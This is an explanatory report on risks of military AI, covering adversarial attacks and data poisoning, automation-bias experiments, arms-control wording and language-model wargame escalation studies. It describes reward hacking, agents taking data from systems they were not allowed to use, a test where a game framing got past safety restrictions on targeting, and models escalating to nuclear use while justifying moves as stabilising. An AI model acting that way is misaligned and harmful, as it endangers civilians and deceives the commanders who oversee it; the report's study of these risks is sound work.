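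A model can also fail because its designers gave it the wrong goal. In one method of training, a program receives a numerical reward for desired behaviour and adjusts itself to collect as much as possible. Puscas imagines a program that earns a reward for each military truck it detects in an area. It could score well by circling a small patch and repeatedly detecting the same truck. Engineers call this reward hacking. They catch many cases during training but cannot count on catching them all as systems grow more complex. The truck example is adapted from a well-known one about a cleaning robot that scattered dust and collected it again.

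### Deliberate deception and poisoned data

An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes subtle changes to the system's input, for instance with camouflage designed to mislead object-recognition software. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns, so the damage may be done months before anyone uses the weapon. In a sponge attack, the attacker feeds the system inputs that use up its computing power until it slows down or stops.

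Attackers can also prepare by copying the model. They submit many inputs, record the outputs and build a close imitation to practise on. According to Puscas, the best methods produce almost perfect copies, and they are most effective when the attacker already knows something about the model. Armed forces therefore have a reason to limit who can query a system, as well as who can access its code.

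*AI Risks Taxonomy* (Puscas, 2023), a shorter version of the same research, explains that an attacker could also make a drone misclassify targets without touching it, by breaking into the model that its manufacturer used. Developers often adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch, which gives an attacker more places to intervene. Attacks can require less expertise than building the model. Developers cannot always patch the weakness as they would in ordinary software, because closing one gap may open another or reduce performance too much.

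Puscas estimates that open sources typically account for 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many states. If analysts use a language model to summarise that material, an adversary can feed it false articles or images without hacking anything. On the battlefield, simple methods may be enough to fool AI systems. The drone maker who spoke to Military Times estimates that camouflage already defeats much of the automatic targeting in Ukraine.

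### Opacity

A modern neural network labels an image through a very large number of small calculations, and even its developers usually cannot explain a particular result in terms a person could check. If a program marks a building as a command post, the analyst sees a score but cannot tell whether it came from the antennas on the roof, the vehicles outside or a resemblance to another building in the training data, even though perhaps only one of these would justify an attack.

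A confidence score does not solve this. The US Air Force's experimental program was overconfident, so an officer who checked only its low-confidence results would have missed most of the errors. Testers can partly correct for overconfidence by comparing scores with actual results, but the comparison holds only for conditions like those of the test.

Opacity can also hinder investigations of alleged violations of humanitarian law, which states have a duty to conduct. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a system produced its output. Techniques for explaining AI decisions exist, but they remain difficult to apply to complex military systems. As a minimum, Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest thorough documentation and procedures for preserving evidence. With the input and the software version on record, investigators could at least rerun the case,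 even if nobody can explain the model.

### The same error in every copy

Two analysts who look at the same image will often make different mistakes, but two copies of one model, given the same image and settings, will usually make the same mistake. If three people each miss a problem 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in one of 1,000 cases. If they instead rely on three screens running the same model, the figure could be close to one in ten. The figure for real staff is somewhere between the two, since people who trained together also share blind spots.

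*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concludes from the Iran campaign that AI is now central to American warfighting. Because Claude is built into Maven, a weakness in that one model could affect many target lists on the same day. In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in most of its attempts, which suggests that asking the model again offers little protection. Persi Paoli and colleagues expect allies to share models and training data, which would spread the same faults between countries.

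Using several models would reduce this risk, but only if they differ in their data and origins as well as their brand names. However, a headquarters that uses a variety of AI tools without a common approach will find it harder to track errors or warn others about them. US forces already use AI in this way, according to *Americká armáda už masivně využívá AI. A chybuje*, a report by the Czech public television channel ČT24.

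### Systems that fail together

Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that new faults can appear when AI components join a larger network, even if each component has passed its own tests. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten components with two possible states each produce 1,024 combinations, and differences in weather and enemy behavior add more.

The clearest military example is a near miss in spring 2026. During the war with Iran, US forces circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from AI, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to ČT24, an analyst gave a chatbot data from a cargo list, and the chatbot used public and classified information to infer that the ship held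 nuclear material. The analyst then used a second AI tool to put the answer into the military's standard report format.

Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* reports that senior officers cancelled an operation to board a ship after analysts rechecked the AI-generated claim behind it and found it baseless. Troops were preparing to board and fighter jets were already in the air. One source said the episode "almost started a war". The account comes from unnamed sources, and it is not clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system.

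The second tool worked as intended, producing a document in the correct form. That may have made matters worse, because a claim that would have looked doubtful in a chat window reached commanders looking like finished intelligence. Testing either tool alone could easily have missed this problem. Requiring every AI-assisted report to link each claim to its original source would address it, and would also have helped the analysts who eventually checked the claim. Systems on opposing sides can also interact, which risks escalation faster than commanders can intervene.

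### Language-model agents

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent uses a language model to plan a series of steps and carry them out with other software, for example by searching databases, running code or sending messages. In the ship case, a person carried the false claim from one tool to the next. An agent with access to both tools could have done the whole job and sent the report without the analyst having to read the answer.

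Agents can also go beyond their instructions. The cause may be similar to reward hacking, in that the agent pursues the stated task and treats restrictions as obstacles. An agent told to complete a target file by noon might take data from a system it was not meant to use, or fill an empty field with a guess. Such incidents in civilian tests and office work are relevant to armed forces because, as ČT24 notes, military AI systems are very similar to civilian ones. They suggest that written instructions are a weak limit. Stronger limits are outside the model, such as narrow access rights, separate networks, complete logs and human approval before any irreversible step.

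In the Vals AI test, the weakness was instead that models followed instructions too readily. They selected targets with almost no objections, and testers got past the safety restrictions by presenting the mission as a computer game. Most models continued even after being told about casualties. An armed force therefore cannot rely on a commercial model's safety training to stop an unlawful attack.

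These findings do not show how often a military agent would break its limits. Testers often design scenarios to provoke failure, so failures may be far more common in those scenarios than in routine work. A closed military network may also give an agent fewer ways to exceed its task, although the consequences could be worse if it did. An agent that gets around a restriction is not necessarily pursuing a hostile aim, since a badly specified task is enough to explain it. ČT24 reports that there is no evidence so far of the United States letting AI attack and kill on its own. The more immediate danger is that people will act on a false reason supplied by software, as they began to do in the ship case.

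## Does keeping a person in the decision prevent errors?

Senior officers called off the boarding of a Chinese ship because analysts checked the evidence behind an AI-generated claim. At Minab, reviewers approved a target with an outdated label. People were involved in both decisions, but only the analysts in the ship case checked the information against its source in time. Most proposals for governing military AI rely on human control, so states need to know when a reviewer is likely to catch a mistake.

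### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), for example by approving a strike on a farm truck that software has labelled as a launcher. It can also lead a person to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) add in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the operators' established practice was to favour the automated settings.

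People also reject good advice from automated systems, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

Teaching officers to distrust software can reduce over-reliance, but they may then ignore its correct warnings too. Better software does not remove the difficulty either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that users who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one.

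### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds per picture, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

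Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, switching measures reliance, not error, because people can switch to a right answer. The estimate for people with the most background also rests on few participants, since only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

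In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages appear to be shares of all easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model are about 8% and 18%.

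Cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44.4% and 45.1%, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI advice is much more common than automation bias. Both figures are probably too high. They are based on about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, which suggests that they include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

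The cadets' advantage may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study can't prove it. Cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, with 77% of practice answers right, while the public's 52% was barely better than guessing, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets are also not experienced targeting officers.

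The largest test on military personnel found too little trust in software rather than too much. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would do heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Explanations also led people to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully, according to the abstract (reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

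Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. It measured people's willingness to approve a strike, not whether they chose correctly. People may also take more care in an experiment than in a headquarters with hundreds of targets to process. That could explain why the result differs from the accounts of officers in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds on a name. Kahn and colleagues, however, think those accounts were probably wrong and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

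An Australian experiment found that AI labels, whether correct or wrong, had almost no effect on the accuracy of decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 cadets to act as gunners protecting colleagues. Each watched 12 short clips of a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and chose whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label on the screen, some a wrong one and some none. In clear footage, cadets chose correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with no label and 75.9% with a wrong one. Labels made no significant difference in blurred footage either. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

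In the aircraft and Australian experiments, about half of the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to ignore it. Armed forces would normally field software that is right more often, and users might then check it less. Participants in the aircraft test also had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone reviewing targets usually sees the software's answer first.

Wrong advice had a much stronger effect in a civilian study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025). When the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

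### A list of flags, worked through

Experiments like these measure single decisions, while a headquarters reviews long lists. In a hypothetical example, a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and flags 90% of the targets and 5% of the other objects. As in the earlier case of vehicles in a city, most flags are wrong. Only 90 of the 585 flagged objects, about 15%, are lawful targets.

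Human reviewers then approve 95% of the correct flags (about 86) and 30% of the wrong ones (about 149). They remove more than two-thirds of the wrong flags, but only about 37% of the objects they approve are lawful targets. They never see the ten lawful targets that the system missed.

At two minutes per flag, the review takes 19.5 hours. If a commander wants the list in one hour, the headquarters needs 20 reviewers, or a single reviewer must decide on a flag every six seconds.

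The result depends heavily on how many wrong flags reviewers approve. About two-thirds of the approved objects would be lawful targets if reviewers followed wrong advice as rarely as the West Point cadets did, and about a fifth would be if they followed it as often as the tutors did. Those experiments involved different tasks, so the figures give a plausible range and not a forecast.

A second reviewer who was equally good and fully independent would raise the share from 37% to about 65% and add nearly eight hours. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers miss some of the same errors.

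Better software would help more. If the system flagged only 1% of the other objects, the same reviewers would reach 74% in about six hours. Even if they grew complacent as mistakes became rarer and passed 60% of the wrong flags, the share would still be about 59%.

### Time pressure, workload and lost skill

Researchers have tested time pressure less directly than trust. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and showed aircraft that were harder to see, so the study can't separate the two effects. The clips in the Australian study lasted about 20 seconds, and some cadets said they felt no urgency.

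There is still reason to expect pressure to weaken review. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes, cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complexity can make oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) reports that studies of algorithm-assisted decisions outside the armed forces have found that human oversight often becomes a procedure rather than a real check. Organisations can encourage this through interfaces that make agreement effortless and managers who treat the AI as an authority, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

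Legal judgements often depend on technical detail. This is a problem for the hope that software will handle the detail and leave people more time for strategic and legal choices, a division of labour described in Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. If software reports that a truck is carrying a launcher, a commander who never sees the evidence can't judge whether the cargo is actually pipes.

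People can also lose the skill that review requires. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that an AI aid can improve a team's results today while weakening its members' ability to do the task alone. It also cites an experiment in which people kept repeating an AI's biases after they stopped using it. An analyst who has spent a year confirming a system's flags may become worse at spotting a launcher in raw video, and therefore less able to recognise a wrong flag or keep working when the system fails. The evidence comes mainly from civilian tasks, and it is unknown how fast targeting staff lose such skills.

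Even if staff review each target carefully, the total number of strikes can still be a problem. The law permits attacks on military objectives but does not oblige an armed force to strike all of them. The number of targets staff could find used to limit the number of strikes, and software largely removes that limit. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this could greatly increase destruction even if every strike were lawful. They propose, among other remedies, presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and that armed forces in a bitter war might cause similar destruction without the software.

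### When review works

Reviewers are more useful if they form their own view before they see the machine's. For example, an analyst could describe what is in an image before seeing the software's label. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they deliberately slow people down.

Splitting a question into smaller ones can also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and was mostly wrong. Showing people the model's most likely answers helped them only when the model was right. When it was wrong, they adopted its answer more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. A targeting team could ask one analyst when an image was taken and another whether the building has a separate entrance, without telling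 either that the software has marked the building as a command post.

A reviewer also needs evidence that did not come through the software, such as the satellite photos that showed the school in Minab. More time to review will not help if the software and the reviewer rely on the same outdated record.

Explanations need testing before anyone relies on them. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. In the Israeli study, more detail made people as willing to accept software's advice as a human officer's. That is an improvement only if they accept more correct recommendations without accepting more wrong ones.

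Finally, reviewers need enough time and the authority to refuse. *Trust by Design?* proposes a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force. It would record who does which task, how heavy the workload is, how the system fails and who may intervene or abort. A headquarters could also add known false targets to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. This would help show whether a reviewer who has never rejected a target has excellent software or isn't checking.

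### People also make mistakes without AI

Supporters of these tools reply that unaided people also make many mistakes. Without a label, the Australian cadets chose wrongly in about a fifth of the clear clips and a third of the blurred ones. They often mistook an unusually shaped camera for a weapon. In the worked example, checking all 10,000 objects by hand at two minutes each would take 333 hours. People who misjudged 5% of the other 9,900 objects would produce the same 495 wrong flags.

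A fair test of whether keeping a person in the decision prevents errors would compare people alone, software alone and the two together on the same cases. It would also measure the time each takes and the harm each mistake would cause. Armed forces could run such tests in exercises. It would be unfair to compare software with an ideal analyst, or with an exhausted one if the headquarters could hire more staff.

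The case for human control rests on responsibility as well as accuracy. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful human control over it. Even if a system made fewer mistakes than people, it would still be unclear who was responsible for the mistakes it did make. Requiring a person's approval does not settle that question either, because a reviewer with six seconds per flag might be blamed for a wrongful strike without having had a real chance to prevent it.

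### What the rival phrases would require

Diplomats use several phrases for the human role, and the choice affects what commanders would have to do.

"Meaningful human control" is often read as the most demanding phrase. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines it as direct oversight of a system's actions, with the ability to intervene. The paper criticises the idea for neglecting the chain of decisions before any launch, and prefers the term "command". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) reads the phrase more loosely, saying that it does not require a person to direct every movement of a drone and does not assume that people always judge better than machines.

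The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. A commander can exercise that judgement before launch, when choosing the weapon, the area and the rules of engagement. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

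The Geneva expert group tried to bridge these positions with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By September 2026 the chair had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer came before "control". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the earlier wording encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control. Britain also supported the change. Greece and Panama preferred the original but accepted the new text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the exchange.

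| Phrase | What a commander would have to do | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Understand the weapon, foresee its effects and, on stricter readings, be able to stop it | How much knowledge and supervision is "meaningful" |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judge the weapon, target and setting, possibly only before launch | Who decides what is "appropriate" |
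| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Adjust supervision and limits on targets, area and time to the situation | Whether those limits are compulsory |
| "Control and human judgment" | Judge the expected effects and apply controls, which may be technical | Whether a person must be able to intervene after launch |

The difference is clearest for weapons that must react in seconds. During the September session, Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, saying that in air defence no one could intervene meaningfully in time. The Red Cross took a position between constant supervision and a single decision at launch. It said existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. To control those effects, it wants mandatory limits on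 the types of target, the area and the duration. Canada said the measures should depend on context and should not all be required together.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but governments still interpret it differently. Turkey said "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. Russia wants states to choose the forms of control themselves, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

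None of these phrases sets a minimum time per target or a maximum workload. Diplomats wrote them mainly for weapons that select targets without a person, so an officer who approves 585 flags in an hour could formally satisfy all of them.

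## How could AI make a crisis between states worse?

The mistakes described so far mostly happened inside one armed force. In a crisis, a rival government's reaction can turn one side's mistake into fighting, as nearly happened after the false report about a Chinese ship.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose, but the main worry about military AI is escalation that no government intended. This can start with an accident, such as a drone crossing a border because its navigation failed, or with a deliberate act that the other side finds more threatening than the people who ordered it expected. No war is known to have begun because of an AI system, so most of the evidence comes from simulated crises and from reasoning about how crises unfold.

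### How software could push rivals towards war

The most familiar risk is that AI speeds up combat. If one armed force can find and strike targets in minutes, its rival may fear losing forces before its leaders have met. The rival then lets software handle more steps, such as raising alarms or firing air defences, and the first side speeds up in turn. Both governments may prefer slower decisions, but neither wants to be the only slow one. Eventually a skirmish could spread before either has heard about it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, notes that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces people a battlefield "singularity". It adds that the pressure to move faster also applies to software that only advises.

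Missile warning on the Korean Peninsula already depends on several layers of software. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes a likely route in which sensors on the ground and in space collect data, automated processing merges it, and networked command systems carry the warning to a person. Each layer saves time but also gives an attacker another place to interfere.

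A second danger is that a rival misreads the behaviour of an autonomous system. Governments in a crisis communicate partly through the movements of their forces. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", as CNAS puts it, whereas an autonomous system carries out its programming even when the situation has changed. Suppose a navy programs an uncrewed boat to hold its position, and a rival's ship moves closer to test it. A human captain might give way a little, but the boat stays put. The rival's captain reports deliberate defiance, and the rival sends more ships. The boat's owners gave no new order, so they see those ships as unprovoked. Language models can now interpret vague orders much better than the systems of 2021 could, but the rival still can't see which order or rule caused the boat's behaviour.

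Uncrewed craft could also cause more accidents because armed forces can afford to send out more of them. If, hypothetically, one patrol in 1,000 led to a dangerous encounter, a navy running 500 patrols a year could expect one encounter every two years. If cheap drones let it run 5,000, it could expect five a year, even though each patrol would be as safe as before. After a collision, no crew is on board to radio an explanation, so the other side may assume an attack. CNAS lists the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz as places where drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents by 2021.

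Leaders may also use force more readily when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk. If they expect less opposition at home, they may approve a strike they would otherwise have avoided, and the rival may strike back. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation written in 2023 at the American policy research organisation's graduate school, uses a mathematical model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting, though each effect is marginal and uncertain. The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention in a hypothetical scenario, and that moral arguments mattered most. This is evidence, from one country and one scenario,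 against the idea that people back a war because machines will fight it.

Leaders can misjudge their chances of winning a war as well as the damage it would do. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI might seem to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leadership, and so tempt a government to attack, expecting an easy victory. Germany made a similar mistake in 1914, when it planned to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia.

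Fear of falling behind can lead armed forces to field software too early. A ministry that hears a rival is about to deploy a new system might shorten tests of its own system and send it to a tense border before it is reliable, where it could fail. CNAS argues that this pressure is greatest just before and during wars. It suggests that competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

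The last path concerns deterrence, the use of threats of retaliation to discourage an attack. Nuclear-armed states hide missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a first strike. Software that searches satellite images and other sensor data could make these forces easier to find. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND feared that this could convince governments that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Even if the tracking doesn't work, a government that believes its rival can find its forces may build more weapons, disperse them or plan to fire earlier. The rival could mistake those steps for preparations to attack. A RAND paper gives the example of Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed drone meant to cross the ocean and evade American defences on its own after a first strike on Moscow.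 Software inside nuclear command systems adds further dangers.

### The first tests with language models

Researchers can't experiment with real crises, so they use wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. In 2024, two research teams tested how language models play these games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. They scored actions by severity, from −2 for a conciliatory act to 28 for a violent one and 60 for a nuclear one, with scores roughly doubling at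 each level.

All five models escalated at the start, and none had significantly de-escalated by the end. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. All the models kept increasing their military strength, even though they could have disarmed. However, most of the increases in escalation score between the first and last day were not statistically significant.

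Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran one game with both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models. In the scenario, a US carrier group confronted Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first recommended a response and set rules for a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and killed militia members, and they had to plan the next move.

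Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon handle targeting, though all three models were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. The models failed to reflect differences between people, as telling them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

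Some teams of human experts were told that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. This had no significant effect on their recommendations, but China's behaviour after the misfire did affect their choices.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced what they would do, then chose a private action that could differ. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation. Tactical use means nuclear strikes on battlefield targets, and strategic war means a full nuclear exchange.

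| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

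Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne set deadlines only in some scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios with and without deadlines may explain part of the change.

Payne also tested accidents by giving the program a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The player knew the action was unintended but its opponent did not, as might happen between rivals after a drone malfunction. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the other side would think them reckless. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars resulted from accidents, as it had chosen a lower level of escalation each time. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately.

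A simpler experiment, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), provides further evidence that deadlines matter. Four models played 320 games. Under the basic rules, 65% of games ended in war. That share rose to 100% when the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds and to 81.3% when there were more players, but fell to 42.5% when the players could communicate.

### How stable the results are

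*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent such choices are. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, all eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once might be given a nuclear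 threat as an option when a second attempt would have left it out.

The language a model works in can also affect whether it chooses to escalate. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the strike was unnecessary because the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Telling Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its rate in the same scenario from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, produced a rate of 37%. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it presented the decision as a move in a game because some models refuse to discuss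 a real strike.

Small changes in wording can lower escalation as well as raise it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. A short instruction to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57%, and a setting that made the model's output less random cut it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one model, with ten runs of each version, and did not measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals. An adviser that always counselled restraint could also give poor advice, and whoever writes the instructions could instead make the model more likely to escalate.

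Officers could miss that an AI model is recommending escalation if they judge its advice by the explanations it gives. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that students in the United States had received in four crisis exercises. Depending on the model, agreement with the students' decisions ranged from 25% to 54% in the first round and from 16% to 33% in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models still justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation.

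### Games with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict in which both people and autonomous systems made decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which could be dangerous in a real crisis if the other side missed or misunderstood the change. The study, which RAND calls exploratory, suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a situation.

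CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a tabletop game about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the resulting report argues that the current rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed craft. The participants thought it worthwhile for the United States to adopt new safety rules even if China refused.

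### What simulated crises can show about real governments

These games can show how a particular model responds to a particular prompt, which is useful to a ministry that plans to use the model. They can also show which conditions deserve further study. For example, deadlines led to more violence in two separate experiments, so a ministry could test its own software with and without a deadline.

These simulations can't show how likely a government is to start a war. The simulated leaders in Payne's study had no allies, parliaments or families, and the scenarios were designed to produce a confrontation. The instructions for some scenarios said that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line to explain why it was threatening a nuclear attack. Real leaders also fear nuclear war in a way that a program may not.

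A fixed list of options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed conditional cooperation. The original arms control questions offered only cooperation or refusal, so some of the refusals might have been conditional offers if the list had allowed them.

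Human players are a better guide to how governments would act, but still an imperfect one. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study had a mostly American perspective, and wargame players don't face the real consequences of a wrong decision. A more informative test would be to give real staff officers the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their recommendations. None of the language-model studies discussed here did this.

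### How AI could calm a crisis

Better information can prevent wars that start from a mistake. CNAS points out that AI that collects and analyses intelligence could make military strength easier to judge, so governments could better predict how a war would go and have less reason to risk one. A government that can see a rival's tanks leaving a border after an exercise has no need to mobilise. The benefit depends on the software being accurate and on the rival not fearing for its hidden deterrent.

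Uncrewed craft can also make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation, since nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But drones could also make escalation more likely, because a state may send them where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival may be more willing to shoot them down.

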